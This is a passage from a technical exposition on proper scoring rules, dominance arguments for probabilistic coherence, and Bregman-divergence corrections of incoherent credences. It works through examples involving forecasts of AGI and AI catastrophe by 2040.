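De Finetti first argued for coherence through betting. A forecaster names the prices at which she will trade contracts on each claim, and her prices are incoherent if an opponent can choose trades that make her lose whatever happens. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane report that de Finetti came to dislike the opponent's role, since a forecaster might set her prices according to what she thinks the opponent believes. He therefore offered a second criterion, based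 on squared-error penalties, and proved by projection that both criteria classify the same forecasts as coherent.

Leonard Savage described the wider family of strictly proper rules in 1971, using convex functions like φ. But Schervish and colleagues note that he gave little detail on whether other rules separate coherent from incoherent forecasts as squared error does.

In 1982 Dennis Lindley generalized de Finetti's result to a broad class of scoring rules. He showed that the forecasts that escape domination are those that become coherent after a transformation that depends on the rule. For example, if the penalty is the squared difference between the truth value and the square root of the announced number, a forecaster does best to announce the square of her real credence. Announcing 0.49 for a claim and 0.09 for its negation therefore escapes domination, even though the two add up to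 only 0.58, because their square roots, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to 1. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari 2023) extends Lindley's argument to several non-classical logics.

In 1998, Joyce derived domination from conditions on how to measure accuracy. In *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, Pettigrew (2021) counts six conditions and says that Maher raised serious worries about them. Joyce's later theorem in *Accuracy and Coherence* needs only two conditions, but it covers only lists of exclusive and exhaustive claims.

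Predd and colleagues connected Savage's convex functions to de Finetti's projection through the divergences that Lev Bregman had introduced in 1967. Their theorem, published in 2009, needs no transformation and applies to any finite list of claims, including the AGI forecaster's three.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a finite list of claims, though the world may turn out in infinitely many ways. It would not cover a forecaster who gave a credence for AGI arriving by each of infinitely many future years. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) tries to extend the theorem to such cases. In *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, Nielsen (2022) calls the restriction to finite lists a significant limitation, because the betting argument is not restricted in this way.

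The result also assumes that the scoring rule is additive. Predd and colleagues allow a different strictly proper rule for each claim, so a forecaster could count errors about catastrophe ten times as heavily as errors about AGI and still be sure of an improvement. Their method also extends to certain non-additive rules, which come from convex functions that do not split into a separate part for each claim.

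Pettigrew tried to remove the assumption entirely in 2021. Nielsen found mistakes in the proof, including that it didn't handle infinite penalties, but showed that the theorem was correct. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, independently proved the same result by a different, geometric method. Nielsen also weakened strict propriety. His version requires someone with coherent credences to expect every incoherent forecast to score worse than their own, but allows a different coherent forecast to tie.

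Both proofs concern forecasters who have a credence in every claim that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. The four outcomes in the AGI example give 16 such claims, including one that is always true and one that is always false. The original theorem needs credences only in the three claims she stated.

Continuity is harder to drop because the proof relies on drawing tangents. Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous rules. Schervish and colleagues found that it can fail, leaving an incoherent forecast that no coherent forecast dominates. Under mild conditions, however, a randomized forecast still dominates it. The forecaster selects a randomized forecast by chance, and we average its penalty over the possible selections.

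A scoring rule devised by Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, shows how a random choice between coherent forecasts can dominate an incoherent forecast that no single coherent forecast dominates. There are two outcomes, and higher scores are better. A coherent forecaster who gives each outcome a credence of 0.5 scores about 1.707 in the first and 0.707 in the second. If she favors the second even slightly, the scores jump to about 0.707 and 1.707. If the rule gives some incoherent forecast 1.2 in both outcomes, it can still be proper, because a coherent forecaster always expects at least 1.207 from her own credences. No coherent forecast scores above 0.71 in both outcomes, so none dominates the incoherent one. But tossing a coin between two coherent forecasts, one on each side of the jump, gives an average score of almost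 1.207 in each outcome, which is higher than 1.2.

Pruss gives the exact continuity condition the theorem requires. Some discontinuous rules meet this condition, including rules that treat credences of zero as an exception. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both continuous, so they meet it too.

### Each rule has its own guarantee

The theorem guarantees that, for each suitable scoring rule, some coherent forecast dominates the stated one. It doesn't guarantee that the same coherent forecast does so under every such rule, because the projection depends on φ, which is determined by the rule.

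In the example with E and F, the logarithmic projection is about 0.83 for both claims, while the Brier projection is 0.75. The logarithmic projection lowers the logarithmic penalty in every outcome, but if neither claim is true, its Brier penalty is about 1.37, which is worse than the incoherent forecast's 1.205. Similarly, the Brier projection, which is the reversed correction in the last table, does worse than the incoherent forecast under the spherical score if neither claim is true.

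A single forecast can still dominate under several rules. For example, giving both claims 0.725 lowers the penalty in every outcome under the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores. But the theorem does not guarantee that such a forecast exists for every collection of rules, and Bronfman's objection relies on this. A forecaster who wants the guaranteed improvement therefore has to choose a scoring rule before she can calculate her correction.

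## Computing the correction under the Brier and logarithmic scores

Suppose someone gives a claim a credence of 0.5 and its negation a credence of 0.1, which add up to 0.6 instead of 1. Pettigrew, who uses this example, corrects it in two ways. Squared distance, the divergence of the Brier score, gives 0.70 and 0.30. Generalized Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives about 0.83 and 0.17. A third correction, 0.75 and 0.25, comes from binary KL divergence, which the logarithmic score generates when we score each claim separately as true or false.

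| Divergence | Change to each number | Claim | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (Brier) | Add 0.2 to the credence | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Binary KL | Multiply the odds by 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Generalized KL | Multiply the credence by 5/3 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The odds of a claim with credence *c* are *c*/(1 − *c*), so credences of 0.5 and 0.1 have odds of 1 and 1/9. Tripling these gives 3 and 1/3, which are the odds for 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log-odds.

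A shortcut works for a claim and its negation. A person with a credence of 0.5 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation has in effect given the claim both 0.5 and 0.9. The Brier correction is the average of the two, 0.7. The binary KL correction is instead the geometric mean of their odds, 1 and 9, which gives odds of 3, or a credence of 0.75. Hess and Levine prove a formula for this case.

Pettigrew points out that, of his two measures, squared distance gives the less extreme correction when the credences add up to less than 1, as they do here. When they add up to more than 1, generalized KL gives the less extreme correction. For example, generalized KL corrects 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.64 and 0.36, while squared distance corrects them to 0.70 and 0.30.

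### Two corrections called "KL"

The phrase "the KL correction" could refer to either of two procedures. Write *x* for a stated credence and *y* for its replacement. For each claim, the two divergences are:

- binary KL: *y* ln(*y*/*x*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *x*))
- generalized KL: *y* ln(*y*/*x*) − *y* + *x*

The logarithmic score can be applied in two ways to a list of claims of which exactly one is true. Suppose a forecaster gives three such claims credences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is true. Scoring each claim separately as true or false gives a total penalty of −ln(0.7) − ln(0.8) − ln(0.9), or about 0.69. Scoring the list as a whole counts only the credence in the true claim, which gives a penalty of −ln(0.7), or about 0.36.

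Scoring the list as a whole works only if the credences have to add up to 1. Otherwise, a forecaster could give every claim a credence of 1 and never receive a penalty. Generalized KL prevents this by adding a penalty for each credence, which we can find with Predd and colleagues' formula for recovering a scoring rule from its curve φ. For generalized KL, φ(*x*) = *x* ln *x* − *x*, and the formula gives a penalty of *x* − ln(*x*) if the claim is true and *x* if it is false. The added penalty is therefore *x* in both cases. If the credences add up to 1, the added penalties also add up to 1, so they don't affect which forecast scores better.

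For a claim and its negation, the two methods rank all coherent forecasts in the same order. A coherent forecast that gave probability *p* to whichever came true scores −2 ln(*p*) under one method and 1 − ln(*p*) under the other, and both scores fall as *p* rises. Yet the methods correct credences of 0.5 and 0.1 differently, because a correction also depends on how a rule scores *incoherent* forecasts.

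The extra terms in the generalized KL formula are easy to forget. Hess and Levine explain that *y* ln(*y*/*x*) is not a divergence without them, because it can be negative and its smallest value isn't at *y* = *x*. Minimizing it would change a lone credence of 0.5 to 0.18, even though there is no other credence for it to conflict with.

### The condition for the nearest forecast

All of these corrections follow from one condition. Suppose the corrected credences have to satisfy an equation of the form

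sum over claims of *k* × *y* = *b*,

where each claim has its own coefficient *k*. For a claim and its negation, both coefficients are 1 and *b* is 1.

The three-claim forecast breaks the inequality *a* ≤ *c* + *n*, where *a* is the credence in AGI, *c* in catastrophe and *n* in AGI without catastrophe. The nearest coherent forecast must make the two sides equal. Suppose a coherent forecast has *a* less than *c* + *n*. The stated forecast has *a* greater than *c* + *n*, so a straight line from the coherent forecast to the stated one passes through a point where the two sides are equal. The forecast at that point meets the other three conditions for coherence, because the forecasts at both ends do. It is also nearer to the stated forecast, because the divergence falls all the way along the line. We can therefore use the equation *c* + *n* − *a* = 0, in which AGI has a coefficient of −1 and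 the other two claims have 1.

Now consider a small increase in one corrected credence. It changes the divergence at a rate of φ′(*y*) − φ′(*x*), and it changes the left side of the equation at a rate of *k*. At the nearest forecast, the ratio between these rates has to be the same for every claim. If two claims had different ratios, we could adjust both so that the equation still held and the divergence fell. Calling the common ratio λ gives

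φ′(*y*) − φ′(*x*) = λ*k* for every claim.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for minimizing a function subject to an equation. Kostic and Salzo (2021), in *The method of Bregman projections in deterministic and stochastic convex feasibility problems*, state the condition for any set of linear equations, with one multiplier per equation. Pettigrew proves the case in which every coefficient is 1.

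To find a correction, we put the slope of the relevant curve into the condition:

| Divergence | φ(*p*) | φ′(*p*) | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance (Brier) | *p*² − *p* | 2*p* − 1 | Adds λ*k*/2 to the credence |
| Binary KL | *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) | Adds λ*k* to the log-odds |
| Generalized KL | *p* ln *p* − *p* | ln *p* | Multiplies the credence by *e* to the power λ*k* |

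When exactly one claim on a list must be true, every coefficient is 1. Minimizing squared distance then divides the gap between 1 and the sum of the credences equally among the claims, as long as this makes no credence negative. Minimizing generalized KL divides every credence by that sum. Minimizing binary KL adds the same amount to every log-odds, but with three or more claims we usually have to find that amount numerically.

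### Solving the three-claim forecast

Because AGI has a negative coefficient, the forecaster's 0.5 for AGI will fall, while her 0.05 for catastrophe and 0.35 for AGI without catastrophe will rise.

Under the Brier score, all three credences move by the same amount, *s*. The equation becomes 0.5 − *s* = (0.05 + *s*) + (0.35 + *s*), so 3*s* = 0.1 and *s* is 3⅓ percentage points.

Under generalized KL, we divide the credence in AGI by a factor *t* and multiply the other two by *t*. The equation becomes 0.5/*t* = 0.4*t*, so *t*² = 1.25 and *t* is about 1.118.

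**Binary KL.** We do the same to the odds, which are 1 for AGI, 1/19 for catastrophe and 7/13 for AGI without catastrophe. Turning the new odds back into credences gives

1/(1 + *t*) = *t*/(19 + *t*) + 7*t*/(13 + 7*t*).

Clearing the fractions gives 14*t*³ + 153*t*² = 247. The left side is about 244.5 at *t* = 1.2 and 248.8 at *t* = 1.21, so the solution lies between these two values of *t*. Repeatedly halving the interval gives *t* ≈ 1.2058. Kostic and Salzo note that any single linear equation reduces in this way to one unknown, which we can find by halving intervals or by Newton's method.

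| | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 50% | 5% | 35% |
| Brier | 46.7% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| Binary KL | 45.3% | 6.0% | 39.4% |
| Generalized KL | 44.7% | 5.6% | 39.1% |

In each corrected row, the last two numbers add up to the first, apart from rounding. The Brier row matches the average of the three forecasters' numbers in the earlier example, where each forecaster closed the gap by changing a different number.

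In relative terms, the three corrections differ most in her probability of catastrophe. The Brier correction raises it by two thirds, binary KL by about a fifth, and generalized KL by 12%. All three lower her probability of AGI by 3 to 6 percentage points.

### Two shortcuts that fail

Dividing credences by their sum, as in the generalized KL correction, works only when exactly one of the claims must be true, so it fails here. The sum is 0.9, and dividing by it gives 55.6%, 5.6% and 38.9%. These are still incoherent, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 11.1.

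Another shortcut starts from the outcome probabilities that reproduce her credences: 35% for AGI without catastrophe, 15% for AGI with catastrophe, −10% for catastrophe without AGI, and 60% for neither. We could set the negative probability to zero and divide the rest by their total, 110%. This gives a coherent forecast of 45.5% for AGI, 13.6% for catastrophe and 31.8% for AGI without catastrophe. But if AGI arrives without a catastrophe, her Brier penalty rises from 0.675 to 0.781, so this method, unlike the projection, doesn't guarantee a lower penalty in every outcome.

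### Checking the answer

We can check a projection by calculating how much it lowers the penalty in each outcome under its own rule:

| Outcome by 2040 | Reduction in Brier penalty | Reduction in logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and a catastrophe | 0.0033 | 0.0094 |
| AGI but no catastrophe | 0.0033 | 0.0094 |
| A catastrophe but no AGI | 0.0700 | 0.1966 |
| Neither | 0.0033 | 0.0094 |

As the dominance proof showed, every reduction is at least as large as the divergence from the projection to the stated forecast. The reduction must equal this divergence in every outcome to which the projection gives positive probability. If the computed reductions violate either condition, the calculation is wrong.

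The third row is different because all three corrections give a probability of zero to a catastrophe without AGI. Her original credences implied −10% for this outcome, and the nearest coherent forecast raises that only to zero, the lowest coherent value. A forecaster who thinks such a catastrophe possible may want to give it a higher probability. She could reserve 1% for it, which widens the gap to 11 points, and then split the gap equally. Her credences would become 46.3%, 8.7% and 38.7%. This forecast still has a lower Brier penalty than the original in every outcome, and the smallest reduction falls only from 0.00333 to 0.00330.

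### Why the logarithmic corrections barely move a small credence

For small changes, we can estimate each correction without solving an equation. The difference φ′(*y*) − φ′(*x*) is then close to φ″(*x*)(*y* − *x*), where φ″ is the second derivative and measures how sharply the curve bends. The condition for the nearest forecast becomes

*y* − *x* ≈ λ*k*/φ″(*x*).

If every coefficient is 1 or −1, each claim's share of the gap is proportional to 1/φ″(*x*). This factor is 1/2 at every credence for the Brier score, *x*(1 − *x*) for binary KL, and *x* for generalized KL.

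The correction divides a fixed total change among the claims, and a claim's credence changes more when the penalty for changing it is smaller. Kostic and Salzo give a formula for this penalty, which for a small change is about half the second derivative times the square of the change. Under the Brier score, the second derivative is the same for every credence, so all the credences change by the same amount. Under both kinds of KL divergence, the second derivative is very large near 0, so a credence near 0 changes relatively little.

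For the three-claim forecast, binary KL gives weights of 0.25, 0.0475 and 0.2275. Catastrophe therefore takes 0.0475/0.525, or about 9%, of the 10 points. The estimates are close to the exact changes:

| Change in percentage points | AGI | AI catastrophe | AGI and no AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (estimate and exact) | −3.33 | +3.33 | +3.33 |
| Binary KL, estimate | −4.76 | +0.90 | +4.33 |
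| Binary KL, exact | −4.67 | +0.97 | +4.37 |
| Generalized KL, estimate | −5.56 | +0.56 | +3.89 |
| Generalized KL, exact | −5.28 | +0.59 | +4.13 |

The logarithmic score divides the gap so unequally because changes of equal size in percentage points can add different amounts to the binary KL divergence. Under the Brier correction, moving catastrophe from 5% to 8.3% adds about 0.0098 to the divergence, more than four times the 0.0022 added by moving AGI from 50% to 46.7%. Minimizing the divergence therefore shifts most of the correction from catastrophe onto the other two claims.

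The contrast grows as the credence in catastrophe shrinks. Suppose the forecaster had given AGI 50%, catastrophe 0.5% and AGI without catastrophe 39.5%, which keeps the gap at 10 points. The Brier correction would raise her probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, more than seven times what she stated, while binary KL would raise it to 0.6%.

The estimate is less reliable for large gaps. In Pettigrew's example, where the gap is 40 points, it gives 0.79 for the binary KL correction instead of 0.75. Hess and Levine prove a similar approximation for the size of the divergence when the gap is small.

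### Stating a claim or its negation

The two KL divergences are almost the same for small credences, because *x*(1 − *x*) is close to *x* when *x* is small. They differ sharply for credences near 1. A credence of 0.95 is as easy to move as one of 0.05 under binary KL, but 19 times as easy under generalized KL.

As a result, the generalized KL correction can depend on whether the forecaster states a claim or its negation. Suppose she replaces "AI catastrophe by 2040: 5%" with "no AI catastrophe by 2040: 95%" and leaves her other two numbers alone. The Brier and binary KL corrections don't change. Under generalized KL, however, the 95% is now the easiest of the three numbers to move, and the corrected credences are:

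- AGI: 47.3%
- no AI catastrophe: 89.8%
- AGI and no AI catastrophe: 37.0%

This implies a 10.2% chance of catastrophe. When she stated the same opinion as a 5% chance of catastrophe, generalized KL raised it to only 5.6%. So only the binary logarithmic correction is unaffected by this choice of wording, even though the logarithmic corrections in the main table look alike. Anyone reporting a generalized KL correction should also report which claims the forecaster assessed.

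### Longer lists of claims

A longer list may break several conditions at once, and writing out every condition can be difficult. Hess and Levine avoid this by searching over outcome probabilities. The computer starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1, one for each outcome, and calculates the credence they imply for each claim. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the divergence from those credences to the stated ones, and stops when no adjustment reduces it further.

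Every forecast the computer tries is coherent. Because the divergence is convex, the search can't get stuck at a forecast that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The main obstacle is the number of outcomes, which can exceed a million for a list of 20 claims.

If we already know the conditions, we can instead correct the forecast for one condition at a time, going through them repeatedly. Kostic and Salzo prove that when all the conditions are equations, the forecast approaches, at a steady rate, the nearest one that satisfies them all, provided each step corrects for the equation that the current forecast is furthest from satisfying.

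With inequalities, the same procedure can stop at a coherent forecast that is not the nearest one. Suppose someone gives AGI 30%, catastrophe 70% and AGI without catastrophe 70%. This is incoherent because AGI without catastrophe can't be more probable than AGI, and because the last two claims exclude each other but add up to 140%. Using squared distance, we first replace the 30% and 70% for AGI and AGI without catastrophe with their average, 50%. Catastrophe and AGI without catastrophe now add up to 120%, so we take 10 points from each. The result is 50% for AGI, 60% for catastrophe and 40% for AGI without catastrophe, which is coherent, so the procedure stops. But the nearest coherent forecast is 43.3%, 56.7% and 43.3%. The second correction made part of the increase in AGI unnecessary but didn't reverse it.

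Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by storing the last change for each condition and undoing it before correcting for that condition again. In the example, the second round ends at 45%, 57.5% and 42.5%, and the third at about 43.8%, 56.9% and 43.1%, so the forecast is approaching the right answer. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) uses this algorithm with the divergence we call generalized KL, and cites a theorem that the algorithm converges to the projection. *Regularized Optimal Transport and the Rot Mover's Distance* (2016) also describes a simpler version that doesn't store the changes.

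### Credences of exactly 0 or 1

Neither KL correction can move a credence of 0, because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0. If the forecaster had given catastrophe 0% and kept her other two numbers, the gap would be 15 points, and the KL corrections could close it only by changing her credences in AGI and in AGI without catastrophe. Binary KL would move both to 42.3%, and generalized KL would move both to 41.8%. The Brier correction would raise catastrophe from 0% to 5%, lower AGI to 45% and raise AGI without catastrophe to 40%.

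Binary KL can't move a credence of 1 either, because the odds are infinite, but generalized KL can. If someone is certain of both a claim and its negation, the generalized KL correction halves both credences to 0.5.

A credence of 0 can force drastic changes to other credences. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI 50% but gives both catastrophe and AGI without catastrophe 0%. If AGI arrives, one of those two claims must be true, so the only coherent forecast that keeps both zeros also gives AGI 0%. Minimizing either kind of KL gives this forecast. The Brier correction instead gives AGI 33.3% and each of the other two claims 16.7%.

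Sometimes the logarithmic score provides no correction. If someone assigns credence 0 to both a claim and its negation, every coherent forecast is infinitely far away under either kind of KL divergence, so none is nearest. Hess and Levine's theorem that there is a unique correction therefore requires at least one coherent forecast at a finite divergence.

Many stated zeros are small positive numbers that have been rounded, and the forecaster can avoid these problems by giving the unrounded number. For example, if the credence for catastrophe is 0.5% instead of 0%, binary KL corrects 50%, 0.5% and 35% to 42.7%, 0.7% and 42.0%, which is close to the result for 0%.

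The Brier score has the opposite problem, because its correction can turn a positive credence into 0. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to AGI by 2040, 60% to AGI between 2041 and 2060, and 5% to AGI later or never. Exactly one of these must be true, but the credences add up to 125%. Taking a third of the excess from each would leave the last claim with −3.3%, so the nearest coherent forecast under the Brier score is 50%, 50% and 0%. Binary KL gives 48.4%, 48.4% and 3.2%, and generalized KL gives 48%, 48% and 4%.

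## Correcting a forecast that includes a conditional probability

The corrections so far apply to claims that turn out true or false whatever happens, which isn't the case for catastrophe given AGI. The forecaster in the conditional example gives 50% to AGI by 2040, 25% to catastrophe given AGI, and 5% to catastrophe overall, but the first two numbers imply that the third should be at least 12.5%. If she treats her three numbers as a point in space and moves to the nearest coherent point, she can end up with a worse score than she started with.

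### A coherent set with a curved boundary

Write *a* for the credence in AGI, *r* for the credence in catastrophe given AGI, and *c* for the credence in catastrophe. The probability of AGI with catastrophe is *ar*, and the probability of AGI without catastrophe is *a*(1 − *r*). A coherent forecast must therefore satisfy

*ar* ≤ *c* ≤ 1 − *a*(1 − *r*).

Both limits contain a product of two credences, so the coherent set has curved faces instead of the flat ones in the three-claim example. If a catastrophe required AGI, the coherent forecasts would be the saddle-shaped surface *c* = *ar*.

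A set with faces like these need not be convex, meaning that a straight line between two coherent forecasts can pass through incoherent ones. The two people whose credences we averaged earlier gave coherent forecasts of (90%, 5%, 5%) and (10%, 45%, 5%), but their midpoint is our forecaster's incoherent forecast.

The dominance proof for unconditional claims doesn't carry over to forecasts that include a conditional probability, because it requires every forecast on the straight line from the nearest coherent forecast to a possible outcome to be coherent.

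### What goes wrong with plain squared distance

Suppose the forecaster ignores this problem and minimizes

(*a* − 0.5)² + (*r* − 0.25)² + (*c* − 0.05)²

over all coherent forecasts. The answer lies on the surface *c* = *ar*, at 48.7% for AGI, 22.2% for catastrophe given AGI, and 10.8% for catastrophe.

If AGI arrives without a catastrophe, all three of her forecasts can be scored, against truth values of 1, 0 and 0. Her original Brier penalty is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.315. The nearest coherent forecast does worse, with a penalty of 0.513² + 0.222² + 0.108², or about 0.324.

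The proof breaks down here because the point halfway between the corrected forecast and this outcome is incoherent. It gives 74.4% for AGI, 11.1% for catastrophe given AGI, and 5.4% for catastrophe, but the first two imply at least 8.2% for catastrophe.

### Scoring a conditional credence only when its condition holds

The correction depends on how the conditional credence is scored. Schervish and colleagues follow de Finetti in scoring a conditional credence only if its condition occurs. If AGI arrives, the 25% receives the usual penalty, based on whether the claim is true or false. Otherwise it receives no penalty, much as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is abandoned.

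This convention keeps the rule strictly proper as long as AGI has some chance of arriving. The forecaster's conditional credence affects her penalty only if AGI arrives, and in that case she minimizes her expected penalty by announcing her real credence. If we instead counted the conditional claim as false whenever AGI failed to arrive, we would be scoring the claim "AGI and catastrophe", and someone who believed the 50% and 25% would do best to announce 12.5% instead of 25%.

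We also need to change what we search over. Instead of moving around among triples of credences, we look for the best probability distribution over the four outcomes. An average of two distributions is always a distribution, so the set of candidates is convex. For example, the two people above could have these distributions:

| Outcome by 2040 | First person | Second person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
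| AGI and a catastrophe | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| AGI but no catastrophe | 85.5% | 5.5% | 45.5% |
| A catastrophe but no AGI | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 9.5% | 89.5% | 49.5% |

The average distribution still gives AGI 50% and catastrophe 5%, but its probability of catastrophe given AGI is 4.5/50, or 9%, instead of 25%. The first person's conditional probability of 5% gets nine times the weight of the second person's 45%, because the first person thinks AGI is nine times as likely.

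For each distribution, we calculate how much someone who believed it would expect to save by replacing the stated forecast with the forecast that the distribution implies. We then choose the distribution for which this expected saving is smallest. For unconditional claims the expected saving is just the Bregman divergence, so the method gives the same corrections as before. With a conditional credence, the divergence for that credence is multiplied by the probability of its condition:

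*D* = *d*(*a*, 0.5) + *a* × *d*(*r*, 0.25) + *d*(*c*, 0.05).

*D* is convex in the outcome probabilities. For any fixed replacement forecast, the expected reduction in penalty from switching to it is an average over the four outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in those probabilities. By strict propriety, *D* is the largest of these expected reductions over all replacements, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. A computer search over outcome probabilities therefore works just as it does for unconditional claims.

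### Solving the conditional forecast

As in the three-claim forecast, the minimum gives a probability of zero to a catastrophe without AGI, so *c* = *ar*. Under the Brier score we then minimize

(*a* − 0.5)² + *a*(*r* − 0.25)² + (*ar* − 0.05)².

Setting the rate of change with respect to *r* to zero gives *r* + *c* = 0.3. The conditional credence falls by exactly as much as the credence in catastrophe rises. Since *c* = *ar*, this means *r* = 0.3/(1 + *a*). Doing the same for *a*, and simplifying, gives

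*a* = 0.5 − (0.25² − *r*²)/2.

We can solve these two equations by alternating between them. Starting with *a* = 0.5 gives *r* = 0.2, which gives *a* = 0.4888 and then *r* = 0.2015. Further rounds barely change the numbers, which settle at 48.9%, 20.1% and 9.9%.

The logarithmic score has a shortcut. If AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows, the penalties for the first two credences are −ln(*a*) and −ln(*r*), which add up to −ln(*ar*). The same thing happens in the other outcomes. Together, the two credences are scored by the probability they gave to whichever of these happened:

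- AGI with a catastrophe: 12.5%
- AGI without a catastrophe: 37.5%
- no AGI: 50%

Once we rule out catastrophe without AGI, the forecaster has given catastrophe two different probabilities, 5% directly and 12.5% by implication from her other forecasts. The logarithmic correction takes the geometric mean of their odds, 1/19 and 1/7, which gives odds of 1/√133, or a probability of 8.0%. The other two possibilities are AGI without catastrophe and no AGI. Nothing else in her forecast conflicts with their ratio of 37.5 to 50, so the remaining 92.0% splits in that ratio, into 39.4% and 52.6%. AGI therefore gets 8.0% + 39.4% = 47.4%, and catastrophe given AGI gets 8.0/47.4, or 16.8%.

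| | AGI | AI catastrophe given AGI | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Plain squared distance | 48.7% | 22.2% | 10.8% |
| Brier | 48.9% | 20.1% | 9.9% |
| Logarithmic | 47.4% | 16.8% | 8.0% |

In each corrected row, the first two numbers multiply to give the third, apart from rounding. The Brier correction lowers the conditional credence more than plain squared distance does, because the Brier score counts a change to that credence only if AGI arrives, which gives the change about half the weight. The credence in catastrophe then needs to rise less. The logarithmic correction raises it less than the Brier correction does, as in the three-claim forecast.

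The Brier penalties show whether the remedy has worked:

| Outcome by 2040 | Stated | Plain squared distance | Brier correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and a catastrophe | 1.7150 | 1.6644 | 1.7114 |
| AGI but no catastrophe | 0.3150 | 0.3239 | 0.3114 |
| A catastrophe but no AGI | 1.1525 | 1.0329 | 1.0518 |
| Neither | 0.2525 | 0.2490 | 0.2489 |

The Brier correction lowers the penalty by about 0.0036 in each of the three outcomes to which it gives positive probability, and by about 0.10 if a catastrophe happens without AGI. The logarithmic correction lowers the logarithmic penalty by about 0.0185 in the same three outcomes, and by about 0.52 if a catastrophe happens without AGI. The plain squared-distance correction does better than the Brier correction if there is a catastrophe, but it is not guaranteed to lower the penalty if AGI arrives safely.

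### Why the remedy always works

We can prove this without geometry. Let *w* be the distribution that minimizes the expected saving, *q* the forecast it implies, and *m* the minimum expected saving. For any outcome, we can shift a small fraction *t* of the probability in *w* onto that outcome. The new distribution implies a slightly different forecast, *q*′.

Someone who believed the new distribution would expect switching from the stated forecast to *q*′ to reduce the penalty by at least *m*, because *m* is the smallest expected reduction for any distribution. This expected reduction is a weighted average of the expected reduction under *w*, with weight 1 − *t*, and the reduction in the chosen outcome, with weight *t*. The expected reduction under *w* is at most *m*, because *q* is the best forecast for someone who believes *w*. Since the average is at least *m*, the reduction in the chosen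 outcome must also be at least *m*.

As *t* shrinks to zero, the forecast *q*′ approaches *q*. Because the scoring rule is continuous, switching to *q* must also lower the penalty by at least *m* in that outcome. The outcome was arbitrary, so the same bound holds in every outcome.

The argument assumes that *w* gives AGI a positive probability. Otherwise *q* would not include a definite credence in catastrophe given AGI, and *q*′ might not approach it. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the assumption holds whenever the forecaster's three credences are strictly between 0 and 1. The assumption also ensures that *m* is positive, since *m* could be zero only if *q* equaled her stated forecast, which is incoherent.

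Schervish and colleagues prove domination in a similar way, using the minimax theorem from game theory. They consider a game in which the forecaster picks a replacement forecast and an opponent picks the distribution over outcomes to make her expected improvement as small as possible. The opponent's best choice is the distribution *w*. The forecaster expects to improve even against *w*, so the theorem implies that some replacement improves her score in every outcome.

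### Converting the conditional credence first

The forecaster could instead remove the conditional credence before correcting anything, by multiplying 50% by 25% to get 12.5% for "AGI and AI catastrophe", and then use the ordinary method for three unconditional claims. Under the Brier score, the only conflict is then between 12.5% and 5%, so both move to their average, 8.75%. AGI stays at 50%, which implies 17.5% for catastrophe given AGI.

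This correction lowers the forecaster's penalty in every outcome if she is scored on the 12.5% joint probability, but not if she is scored on the 25% conditional probability. In the second case, her penalty rises from 0.2525 to about 0.258 if neither AGI nor a catastrophe happens, and from 1.715 to about 1.763 if both do.

Under the logarithmic score, the conversion moves 12.5% and 5% to the same 8.0% as before, but it leaves the credence in AGI at 50%, whereas the conditional method lowers it to 47.4%. So a forecaster should correct the numbers she expects to be scored on, and anyone reporting a correction should say whether it started from the conditional credence or the converted one.

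### Two definitions of coherence

The betting argument also extends to conditional credences. A bet on catastrophe given AGI is called off, with the stake returned, if AGI doesn't arrive. At our forecaster's prices, she should be willing to make three trades:

- pay 25 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives and a catastrophe happens, with a refund if AGI doesn't arrive
- pay 12.5 cents for a contract that pays 25 cents if AGI arrives
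- accept 5 cents for promising to pay $1 if a catastrophe happens

She loses 7.5 cents in three of the outcomes and $1.075 if a catastrophe happens without AGI. The sure loss of 7.5 cents matches the 7.5-point gap in her forecast.

Schervish and colleagues call a set of conditional credences incoherent if some combination of bets at those credences guarantees a loss. They prove that, for every continuous strictly proper rule with penalties bounded below, some coherent forecast receives a lower penalty than the incoherent one in every outcome. The result covers the Brier and logarithmic scores, and allows a different rule for each credence.

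Their definition of coherence is lenient about conditions that might have no chance of occurring. Their example is two claims that can't both be true, with credences of 0.9 and 0.7 given the same condition. Suppose someone states only that catastrophe given AGI is 90% likely and that no catastrophe given AGI is 70% likely. The definition counts these credences as coherent even though they add up to 160%, because every bet is called off if AGI never arrives, so no opponent can guarantee a profit.

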